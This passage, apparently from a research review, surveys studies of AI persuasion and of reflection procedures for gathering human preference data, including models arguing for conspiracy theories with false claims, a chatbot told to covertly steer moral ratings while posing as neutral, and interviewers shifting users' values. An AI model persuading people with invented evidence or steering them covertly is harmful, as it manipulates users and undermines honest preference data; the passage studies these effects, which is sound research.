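| The AI system tried to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Its replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| People knew that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| People were told that it was a debate | 11.9 |
| It used no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. The groups were too small to detect differences under about six points, so some of the other changes may have mattered a little.

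In another experiment with 903 people, conversations with GPT-5.2 lowered participants' confidence in their theory by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 in a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic. A single written message instead of a conversation lowered it by 11.8 points. Of the people who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% leaned against it after the conversation. Even among people whose friends and family mostly shared the theory, the conversation lowered confidence by about seven points more than the control did. That counts against the idea that people have too much to lose by questioning what their group believes.

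The AI system always argued against the theory in these conversations, so they don't show whether it would have been less persuasive arguing for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had it argue for the theory as well. Participants picked a theory they were unsure about, and their starting confidence averaged about 55. A separate AI system with internet access rated 91% of the theories false and checked the factual claims made in the arguments.

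| Model and instructions | Change when arguing against the theory | Change when arguing for it | False claims when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 12% | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 5% | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 | 4% | 6% |

In the top two rows, the model moved people about as far towards the theory as away from it, and the differences are well within chance. People also rated its arguments for the theory as stronger than its arguments against. The true side still had some advantages. In the experiment behind the top row, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, and 7% did when it argued for it. A follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims also left people less convinced of the theory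 than they had been at the start.

Truth won clearly on the Linda problem but not here because, in a logic problem, the listener already has every premise and needs to check only the steps. An argument about aircraft contrails depends on facts the listener doesn't know, and a valid argument can rest on an invented fact. In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, people who are wrong can't recognise the right answer because they can't check the information behind it.

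The bottom row of the table fits this explanation. When the model was told to use only accurate claims, it became about two thirds less effective at promoting the theories but stayed about as effective at arguing against them. A false theory has less accurate evidence for it than against it, so the instruction mainly weakened the arguments for the theories. An opponent in a debate could have a similar effect by pointing out made-up claims, though this experiment did not include one. The outcome also depends on the model, since GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory.

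### Persuasion on political questions

Most political questions have no answer that can be checked, but the factual claims people make about them often can be. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured both persuasion and accuracy. They had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 claims the models made. The strongest models were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Grok-3, all since overtaken.

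Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to a person's moral values and a method based on long, sympathetic conversation did worse than that instruction. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept around 40% of the original shift.

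The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. But instructing a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. People seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence, and models that made more claims got more of them wrong. Lying may have added nothing because a political position usually has some true evidence in its favour, which most of the conspiracy theories lacked.

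*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI systems increased political actions such as signing petitions, which suggests that these effects extend beyond opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems are now more persuasive than human experts in written conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results do not show whether the better political position wins. The researchers assigned the model a position on each of 707 issues, which were politically balanced. If a model moves someone ten points towards supporting a higher tax, researchers can count its false claims, but they cannot score the person's new opinion as right or wrong.

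### Debates without an answer key

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on questions where no side is demonstrably right, mostly moral dilemmas. They couldn't test whether the true side wins, so they tested whether models argue better for positions they favour. They put each question to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

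All four models won more often when they argued for the side they leaned towards. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, if lying means arguing against what one believes. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the models' leanings, it rated the arguments that models made against their own leanings as clearer and more relevant.

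The judge's leanings could explain the wins. When the debaters presented their arguments simultaneously, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing and whichever side each took. Language models learn from similar text, so the debaters and the judge may often have favoured the same side. A debater arguing for the side it favoured would then often be arguing for the side the judge already favoured.

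When Carro and colleagues described a judge who disagreed with a model and then let the model choose its side, it often switched to the judge's side. It rarely switched without such a description. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* that language models accept direct harm for a greater good more readily in groups than alone, as humans do.

On the science questions, the researchers could tell that Gemma's preference for the opening argument was a fault because it led to wrong answers. They could also detect a bias towards one speaker without an answer key. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in every pairing of models except one. But the same method can't show whether the judge's steady preference for one side of a moral dilemma is prejudice or good judgment.

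## How are people asked to reflect before their preferences are recorded?

When a question has no answer key, a human's verdict is as hard to assess as an AI judge's. Some developers and researchers have therefore added a reflection procedure, meaning any step where people think, explain themselves, answer an interviewer or deliberate before their judgment is recorded as preference data.

### Ordinary preference collection

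Suppose a user asks an AI system whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. In ordinary preference collection, a paid rater working alone reads two answers and clicks on the one they think is better, without giving or hearing any reasons. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) describes how raters often complete dozens of such tasks on online platforms that reward speed and agreement. When raters disagree, developers usually take the majority's choice or an average.

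The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. In the standard version, if answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores to fit the ratings. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, the gap between the scores will settle near 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% predicted chance that a rater prefers A. The gap would be the same whether the 30 people who preferred B had spotted a false statistic in A or had only skimmed both answers. The AI system then learns to produce answers that score highly.

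Having to pick a winner also hides indecision. In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026), Montréal residents compared AI-generated pictures of public spaces and could choose "neutral". In one workshop, they chose it in 1,100 of 2,100 comparisons. The method used to train the image generator could learn only from pairs with a winner, so training left out the neutral choices. People who pick a winner may also pick a different one another day, which a later section covers.

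Reflection procedures differ in where the reasons come from, who reads them and what the organisers keep.

| Procedure | Who supplies the reasons | Who sees them | What the organisers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | The rater, who also gets some ready-made criteria | The organisers | Rankings, explanations and rated criteria |
| Reflexive annotation | The rater | The researchers | Ratings, marked passages and notes on how the rater's background mattered |
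| Exploring alternatives | A language model | The rater | Verdicts on lines of reasoning, and a description of the ideal answer |
| Interviews with peer votes | The rater, then a language model that writes stories | Other participants, in the form of stories | Values, and votes on which are wiser |
| Group discussion | The members of the group | The whole group | Private ratings, group ratings and recorded reasons |

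### Written reasons

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who judged AI answers to questions on which people's values differ, including the one about a basic income. For each question, they ranked four answers and explained their choice in writing. They also rated ready-made criteria from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to +10 (the answer should do this), and could add their own.

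Participants ranked the answers before rating the criteria, so those ratings could not change the ranking. Some of their explanations may be justifications they found afterwards, as Haidt argued about moral judgments.

OpenAI wanted to know whether people agreed with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model, rank the same four answers by how well they followed the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI used the written explanations to check whether people supported a proposed change to the Spec, and adopted some of the changes.

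The 80% figure measures agreement with OpenAI's rules as one of its models interpreted them. It would be just as high if the participants and the Spec were wrong in the same way. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also says that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that better methods would allow more time for deliberation.

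Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the criteria into a public dataset called *CoVal*, which contains around 15,000 criteria for 986 questions. They score an answer by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets. In the full version of the dataset, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average of 6, its weight is 12 (6 × 2). If one person thinks of a better criterion and rates it 10, its weight is only 10, because no other participant saw it or could rate it. Unlike the one correct member of a group discussing a logic problem, this person has no chance to convince the others.

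Participants also could not respond to people who disagreed with them. One question asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. On average, the people who rated the relevant criteria wanted the answer both to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it and to explain the Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated criteria that do not conflict, and for this question it omits both of these. Language models and human reviewers made that selection, which removed the conflict without any debate.

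In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the questions. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of pairs, where chance would give half. The criteria therefore capture part of what people like, including people who had not helped to write them. Hitzig and colleagues did not test whether writing reasons improved anyone's judgment. If the crowd had liked a flattering but misleading answer, criteria that favoured that answer would have done well in this study.

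### Reflecting on one's own background

Arzberger and colleagues study reflexive annotation, in which raters consider how their own lives shape their judgments. They recruited 30 paid participants through Prolific and asked them to name their ethnicity, gender and ability, and to note how each had affected them. The participants then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. Finally, they went back and highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each passage with the relevant parts of their identity, and explained their choices.

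One woman had rated the job advertisement "very fair". When she read it again, she noticed that it required native English speakers, which would exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. Whether the advertisement is fair has no provable answer, but her later judgment was better informed because it took account of something she had missed. She gave the rating before this reflection, so training a reward model only on the ratings would use her first answer.

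Other responses were less useful. One participant criticised an advertisement for excluding people on low incomes but tagged the passage with her gender. Another wrote only "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such brief answers as a choice to hold back from a personal and tiring task. Some of the five participants interviewed described painful memories or guilt about their advantages. The task took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, or about £4.80 for two ratings.

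The study was qualitative and had no control group. Arzberger and colleagues looked for patterns in what people wrote and did not test whether reflection changed ratings in general. The texts contained deliberate cues about gender, and participants had just spent time thinking about their identity. They might have given different reasons if they had instead been asked to think about, for example, what an employer needs from a secretary.

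### Exploring answers one had not considered

People who reflect on their own can use only the reasons they think of. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, used language models to suggest more reasons. Their software arranges possible answers to a question in a tree. At each branch, the user chooses between assumptions or priorities, and can go back to see where another choice would have led.

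Five computer science graduate students tried this on requests from *CoVal*. Each spent about ten minutes ranking the four original answers, then described the ideal answer and the factors it should take into account. They then spent about 35 minutes exploring the tree and marking paths as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable. Finally, they said whether their views had changed.

Two of the students changed their ideal answer. One of them considered a question about why skin-whitening products are popular in some Asian countries, and at first wanted the AI system to begin with the harm they do. After exploring the tree, this student preferred an answer that gave the historical and commercial background and asked which aspect interested the user. Another student considered an objection but kept the same ideal answer, which was to refuse to polish an essay that called European colonisation a blessing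 for indigenous people. This student thought of allowing the request as a class exercise, but went back to refusing after realising that people could use that as an excuse.

Three students became more confident and two became less confident. One of those two said that gaining clarity had lowered their confidence. By contrast, people nearly always felt surer after the group discussions that Silver and Mellers studied.

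Ye and colleagues relied on the students' own accounts of what had changed and why, rather than judging the results against an outside standard. All five students ranked answers first and then spent over three times as long using the tree, so the extra time could explain some of the changes. The tree can also steer people towards the considerations the models included. In a parallel trial on philosophical questions, one participant found the tree helpful but worried about letting its structure take over their inquiry.

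### Interviews, values cards and stories

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that combines an interview with votes by other participants. In the trial, 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, each chose one of three divisive requests to an AI system. The requests came from a Christian girl seeking advice about having an abortion, a parent whose son would not do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

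A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked each participant what the AI system should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good the rule protected, when the person had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. It then wrote a values card, a short list of what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. The list leaves out anything that is only a means to an end. For someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, the card would include whether the place allows an intimate conversation, but not whether it is open. Participants could ask for changes to their card, and 97% ended up with a card.

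The interview can change a view as well as clarify it. One participant began by saying that abortion is murder, and the chatbot produced a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this should apply only to Christians, because other religions are false. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with other users, and the participant accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians". However, the researchers wanted the results to guide a single model for everyone, so the card expresses a more tolerant view than the participant had agreed to.

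Next, GPT-4 took pairs of similar values and wrote a story about a person who moves from one to the other. For the request about homework, one pair was "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity". GPT-4 first answered questions about what both values were really for, what the person had come to understand about discipline, and how each item on the first card should change. It then wrote the story in the first person. The narrator used to force themselves to stick to routines and felt exhausted. After talking to a friend about astronomy, they spent hours reading about it and realised that curiosity could be a more enjoyable way to achieve things.

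Each participant read three such stories, chosen to suit their own concerns, together with the values cards. They said whether the person in each story had become wiser, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure". This was deliberately different from asking which value they preferred. Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else.

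If most voters agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If one voter thinks A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A, D gains from both votes.

The main results measure satisfaction. After the trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair position in the graph. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% had gained respect for the other participants. The method scored higher on such questions than Pol.is, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. But nobody had yet used a model trained on the graph. Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the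 same trial, predicts that satisfaction will probably fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike.

One analysis came closer to testing whether the winning values were good ones. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 interviews in which people said they had had or considered an abortion, and treated this experience as a form of expertise. The most common value in those interviews, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as the researchers included votes from more participants, but slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes. They take this as some evidence that the method finds expertise without anyone choosing the experts. The evidence comes from a single value, though, and depends on the assumption that people who have faced a choice are wiser about it.

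### Would the opposite story have worked too?

The researchers instructed GPT-4 to present each move from one value to another as a plausible gain in wisdom. Voters therefore read an argument for the second value but none for the first, and nobody who valued discipline could reply. A judge who hears from only one AI consultant is in a similar position.

A story in the other direction would be easy to write. Someone takes up one hobby after another, dropping each when the novelty wears off, then joins an orchestra, makes themselves practise every morning, and finds that discipline has given them more than curiosity ever did. If 70% of voters would accept either story, the direction of the arrow would depend on which one GPT-4 happened to write.

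Klingefjord and colleagues describe no experiment in which some voters read a story in one direction and others read its reverse. Voters could reject a story and, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute, could also say that the person had become less wise. The researchers dropped two of 71 possible arrows because voters disagreed about the direction. They call these two "bidirectional", which suggests that some pairs may have had stories both ways, but the Institute doesn't report separate votes for each direction. The small number of disputed arrows could mean that voters agreed about which value was wiser, or that they tended to accept whichever story they read.

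The graph also had almost no loops, in which A is wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. This is weak evidence that voters shared a view of wisdom, because the same pattern would appear if GPT-4 consistently wrote stories that favoured certain values.

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories, and that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the stories with real accounts of how people's values changed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that all three researchers co-wrote, argues that models of human values should distinguish changes that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. A majority vote on a one-sided story cannot make this distinction, and the paper describes models of this kind as still mostly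 theoretical.

### Rating streets together

In *Street Review* (2025), twelve Montréal residents in three groups rated 120 photographs of the city's streets on four-point scales for practicality, aesthetics, accessibility and inclusivity. They first rated the images alone, then discussed their reasons and agreed on a shared rating for each image. A session lasted about three hours, so if every group covered every image, they had at most about 90 seconds for each, including the private rating.

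Mushkani reports that the groups' ratings were not simply averages of their members' ratings. In several cases, the discussion led people to interpret a criterion differently, notice other details in the picture or revise their rating. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that discussion brought people closer together on some criteria, but they still disagreed where they drew on different experiences. Mushkani gives no figures for how far the ratings moved.

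A group rating can differ from the average of its members' ratings for good or bad reasons. Suppose four people rate a street's accessibility 1, 3, 3 and 4, an average of 2.75. The group might settle on 1 because a wheelchair user points out a kerb without a ramp that the others had missed, or on 3 because that is the most common answer. The group learns something from its discussion only in the first case. The recorded reasons could help to tell these cases apart.

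Unlike the Community Forums that Stanford ran with Meta, the Montréal sessions did not end with private answers, so nobody can tell whether the residents accepted their group's ratings or only went along with them. In the groups that Keshmirian and colleagues studied, people only went along with the moral verdicts.

Mushkani also did not compare the ratings with anything outside the discussion. The project could have partly checked the accessibility ratings, for example by testing whether wheelchair users could get down the street. It trained a model on the residents' judgments, and the model explained 89% of the variation in scores held back for testing. This figure measures how closely the model reproduces the residents' judgments, so it would be just as high if they had all missed the same obstacle, such as a high kerb.

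## Which of these limits carry over to reflection procedures?

In the Montréal sessions, a resident might have changed a rating because a neighbour pointed out a missing ramp, or because the rest of the group wanted a different number. Other reflection procedures also leave doubt about why people changed their answers, and the form it takes depends on who supplies the reasons. People may write their reasons privately, as in OpenAI's survey and in reflexive annotation. A language model may interview them or show them alternatives. They may vote on stories about people whose values changed, or discuss a question in moderated groups whose members disagree.

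Any of the limits on argument exchange could affect reflection procedures: nobody may be able to prove an answer, people may hear reasons only from their own side, political identity may distort how they weigh those reasons, or they may go along with others. Researchers have rarely tested these limits on ratings of AI answers, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on moral and political opinions.

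### When nobody can prove the answer

This limit comes from the question itself, so no procedure removes it. Parts of a judgment may still be checkable. The woman who noticed that a job advertisement required native English speakers had found something anyone could confirm by rereading it, and any procedure that makes people look twice can help in this way. But there is no such check for how unfair the requirement is, so something other than proof has to settle that. For a person writing alone, it is mostly the opinion they started with. The order of the stories still influenced Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants even when they were told to consider both sides. In a group, the majority or the most confident member often settles the question, and in an interview, the interviewer may.

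Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested how far a chatbot can move moral judgments. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people with an average age of 23 read about eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and had instructions to lower the rating if it was above 5, raise it if it was below 5, and pick a direction at random if it was exactly 5. For the other four, a control chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

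The persuading chatbot worked much like the interviewer in a reflection procedure. It asked people for the reasons behind their rating, offered a comparison or a common principle, and ended each turn with a question. It could bring up foreseeable harm or the duties of a person's role to raise a rating, and pressure on the person or the chance of putting things right to lower it. Its prompt described it as a "neutral" coach but instructed it never to reveal which way it was steering.

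| Conversation | Average rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Unrelated topic (the same 47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

People's views shifted in the direction the chatbot was instructed to push, and the shift was still there two weeks later. They rated the persuading chatbot about as convincing and likeable as the control chatbot. Teng and colleagues infer from these ratings that people did not notice the influence, but they did not ask participants directly. The chatbot had much less effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved, which its instructions did not mention.

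The sample was small and young. The chatbot also pushed ratings towards the middle, where very high and very low ratings tend to move anyway when people answer again (regression to the mean), so regression could be mistaken for persuasion. To check, Teng and colleagues divided the control ratings into those that had started above 5 and those that had started below. Neither group had changed reliably straight after the conversation, so regression does not explain the immediate shift. By the follow-up, however, control ratings that had started above 5 had also fallen, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about where they were. Part of the gap had therefore closed without any persuasion. The evidence for the immediate effect is much better than the evidence that it lasted.

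Nearly every push was also towards the middle of the scale. A fair-minded interviewer who reminded people of overlooked considerations would lower high ratings and raise low ones too. Researchers would have to choose the direction of the push at random for every rating to show that a chatbot can lead people wherever its designer wants. The experiment does show that a few minutes of polite questions can change a moral rating without seeming unusually persuasive. A developer who saw only the final ratings could not tell whether the questions had informed people or steered them.

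In the trial by Klingefjord and colleagues, the stories resemble the persuading chatbot more closely than the interviews do, because GPT-4 wrote each story to favour one value. The researchers used stories because they thought it was hard for people to judge whether one value was wiser than another without an example. A pair of stories, one favouring each value, would still provide examples but remove the one-sidedness.

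### Hearing only one side

People who write their reasons privately can draw only on reasons they think of themselves. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects opinions. In the experiment, 1,173 Americans each considered one policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. For seven minutes, some watched an unrelated video, some wrote about the policy, and some talked about it with a chatbot. The written exercise asked people for their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone who disagreed might reason.

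People who wrote ended up with slightly more extreme views than those who watched the video. The difference was 0.14 standard deviations, so if views followed a bell curve, the average writer was more extreme than about 56% of the video group. This is weak evidence on its own, because it was one of 18 comparisons made at that stage and only just reached statistical significance. But it agrees with the earlier experiments in which people became more extreme by thinking about an issue or restating their opinion. The difference also appeared even though the instructions asked writers to imagine an opponent's reasons, which should have guarded against it.

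The kind of question a reflection procedure asks may matter. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Philip Fernbach and colleagues in which people became less extreme when they explained step by step how a policy would work, as opposed to listing reasons for their position. OpenAI's survey asked people to explain their choice of answer, which is closer to listing reasons. Writing the explanation could not change their earlier rankings, but it could have affected their later ratings of criteria, though nobody has tested this. Someone who has just defended an answer in writing may rate the criteria that favour it 10 instead of 7.

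An interviewer can supply reasons that a person would not have thought of. Li and colleagues instructed their chatbot, which ran on Google's open model Gemma 4, to stay neutral and help people explore opposing views. Later, the people who had talked to it reported a slightly better understanding of the other side's reasons than the other two groups did. About 30% of them changed their rating of the policy during this stage, compared with 23% of the writers and 17% of those who watched the video.

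But if one language model interviews everyone, it draws on the same pool of arguments each time and will tend to leave out the same things. When many people conduct the interviews, one may forget about privacy and another about cost, and some of these omissions will cancel out. Hundreds of opinions collected by a single model are less independent than they may look, because they share its influence.

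*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) provides the best evidence of such an influence. The researchers asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas posted online. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. After each dilemma, participants rated on a six-point scale how much they resembled people with various values. Before writing advice on the second dilemma, 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The models had instructions to help people reason and never to recommend anything, and the prompt named no values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written passage that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

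The researchers scored how strongly each person favoured personal interests, such as success and independence, over social ones, such as tradition and care for others. People who talked to a model moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal interests than people who read the passage, depending on the model. The difference had disappeared by the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI system.

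A larger sample would not remove a shift like this. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 before the conversations, so if a developer interviewed 500 such people, their average score would typically be off by about 0.84/√500, or 0.04 points, because of who happened to take part. The shift was eight to eleven times as large. Interviewing 5,000 people would reduce the sampling error to about 0.01 points but leave the shift unchanged. Using models from several companies may not help much either, since all three models moved people in nearly the same direction.

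Checking whether participants still disagree with one another would not reveal the influence either. Rahman, Sadek and Desai found no sign that people who had talked to the same model gave more similar advice. Participants borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations, so their advice stayed varied while average values moved together. People who liked the model more did not move further.

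It is uncertain whether the models' choice of arguments caused the shift. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the passage, and nobody in the comparison group spent that extra time thinking alone. Someone who thinks harder about the 18-year-old may reasonably give more weight to what he wants. All three dilemmas set personal interests against social ones, and other topics might have produced a different shift or none. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the direction of opinion change did not differ between people who had talked to a neutral chatbot and people who had not. But that comparison covers the whole experiment, including a later group discussion that could have hidden an earlier effect. The answer people give straight after the interview is the one that matters for preference data.

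The answer trees that Ye and colleagues built have the same weakness if one model fills in the branches for everyone, though they at least show people several lines of argument.

Moderated mixed groups deal best with one-sidedness, because people who hold the other view can give their own reasons for it. But organisers have to find such people. Li and colleagues wanted every group of three to include a supporter and an opponent of the policy. Their recruits leaned so heavily one way on public broadcasting that 53% of the groups discussing it had nobody on the other side. A developer who recruits raters online could easily assemble like-minded groups without intending to.

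One-sided groups may also benefit less from preparation. After the reflection stage, the groups discussed the policy in typed chat, and a language model scored how well people justified their points and how respectfully they treated opposing ones. Groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video, but only if their members disagreed. The topic could explain this instead of the disagreement, because most of the one-sided groups discussed public broadcasting. The same model had also interviewed the participants, so it may have favoured a style they had picked up from it, although a human check of 108 messages supported its scores. The scores measure the quality of the discussion, not whether people reached better views.

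### Political identity in private and in company

Writing in private removes the audience but may not remove political bias, since the people who misread data tables on political topics were also answering alone. A rater comparing two AI answers about abortion might look harder for mistakes in the one that sounds like the opposing party. This is an inference, since those experiments tested how people read data, not how they rate AI answers.

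An interviewer can make the bias worse by using the language of one side. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 Americans rate from 1 to 8 whether the government should spend less or more on defence. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots that gave the same accurate facts. One framed the facts to favour cuts, for example by mentioning schools and health care, another framed them to favour increases, and the third was neutral. On average, people who talked to a framed chatbot moved toward the side it favoured. But when the researchers read the conversations, they found that about a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases.

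Wise and colleagues describe this as a backfire effect, because some people moved further towards their original position. The finding is tentative, because the study lost 178 of its 514 recruits to technical faults, short conversations and unfinished surveys. Large experiments on corrections have also found almost no backfire, although a correction supplies a fact and these chatbots changed only the moral framing. For preference data, the result suggests that the same interview script can draw some people towards a view and put others off it, depending on their politics.

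Klingefjord and colleagues, whose interviewer steered people away from slogans, had a language model judge how ideological each participant's first message was. They found no relation between this judgment and whether the person later said that their values card and votes expressed what they cared about. A developer would need to know whether politics stopped affecting people's votes on the stories, and this result does not show that it did.

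Identity does not prevent people in mixed groups from changing their minds. At America in One Room, the two parties moved closer together, though they still disagreed.

### Going along with others

Conformity is the limit that depends most on the procedure. Someone who writes reasons privately, without seeing other people's answers, has no group view to conform to. At the other extreme, moderated mixed groups supply counterarguments, but their members can also see which view is most popular, and a moderator cannot hide that.

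How much social pressure matters depends on what the organisers record. Deliberative polls, which end with a confidential survey, showed little sign of it. Groups that have to settle on one answer are more susceptible, as Keshmirian and colleagues found with moral verdicts. Recording a private rating after the discussion would remove much of the problem with little extra effort. The Montréal sessions did not do this.

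Collecting ratings privately would not remove all of the group's influence, because people may also come to believe what the group says. In Li and colleagues' experiment, group members' private ratings were closer together after the discussion, whether or not they had reflected beforehand. They may have persuaded one another, or the minority may have assumed that the majority knew better.

People may defer to a language model that interviews them, even though there is no majority to follow. *AI and My Values* (2026) reports a study in which people chatted with a language model and then saw two charts of their values, one based on a survey and one that the model had inferred from the conversation. When participants did not know which chart was which, three quarters thought the survey chart represented them better, and the rest preferred the model's. The model had treated a value as unimportant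 to one participant because he had not talked about it. Its fluent explanation made him start to doubt his own view, and several other participants noticed the same risk. A values card written by the interviewer could also make people doubt their own views, even though they can ask for changes.

People vote on stories individually, so they are under no direct pressure to agree. But the majority still has influence when organisers count the votes, because a minority that was right about a story has no chance to explain why.

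### The limits and the procedures compared

In the table, "tested" means that an experiment examined the procedure or something close to it, usually with moral or political opinions. "Inferred" means that the entry extends results from a different setting or follows from the design.

| Limit | Private written reasons | Interview by one language model | Votes on stories | Moderated mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
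| No answer can be proved | Applies: the starting opinion and the order of cases still count (tested) | Applies: the interviewer's choice of considerations can move people (tested) | Applies: the writer of the story chooses the direction (inferred) | Applies to values, less to facts that members can check (tested) |
| Hearing only one side | Applies: views may become slightly more extreme (tested) | In part: people hear new reasons, but everyone hears similar ones (tested) | Applies: each story argues for one value (inferred) | Mostly does not apply, if organisers can recruit both sides (tested) |
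| Political identity | Applies: privacy does not prevent biased checking (inferred) | In part: the framing attracts some people and repels others (tested) | In part: voters may reject a value that sounds like the other side's (inferred) | In part: the sides move closer but still disagree (tested) |
| Conformity | Does not apply (inferred) | In part: people may defer to the interviewer (inferred) | Does not apply to the vote, but the majority decides the result (inferred) | Applies if the group must agree, much less if final answers are private (tested) |

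Every procedure in the table has limits, but the weaknesses differ, so combining procedures could help. People could write down a first judgment alone, discuss it in a mixed group, and then answer again in private. The first step preserves opinions the group might suppress, and the discussion supplies reasons people missed on their own. Combining an interview with stories would help less if the same model conducted the interviews and wrote the stories.

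### Do preferences have a truth to track?

One could object that these limits don't matter for preference data, because a preference for one AI answer over another is simply what a person wants and, unlike a belief about unemployment, can't be false. If reflection changes it, the person now wants something else, and nobody can call the old or the new preference mistaken.

The objection becomes stronger if people have no preference until someone asks. Psychologists call such a preference constructed, meaning that a person assembles it when asked, from whatever considerations are on their mind. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes preferences as "rarely pre-defined artifacts waiting to be extracted", and uses conversations with a language model to help people form them. It cites research in which people stated more stable preferences after thinking about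 trade-offs. On this view, an interviewer cannot distort a preference that did not exist before the interview.

But people can go wrong by their own standards, even if no outside standard applies. For example, a rater who wants an accurate answer about basic income may prefer one because it cites a convincing study that doesn't exist.

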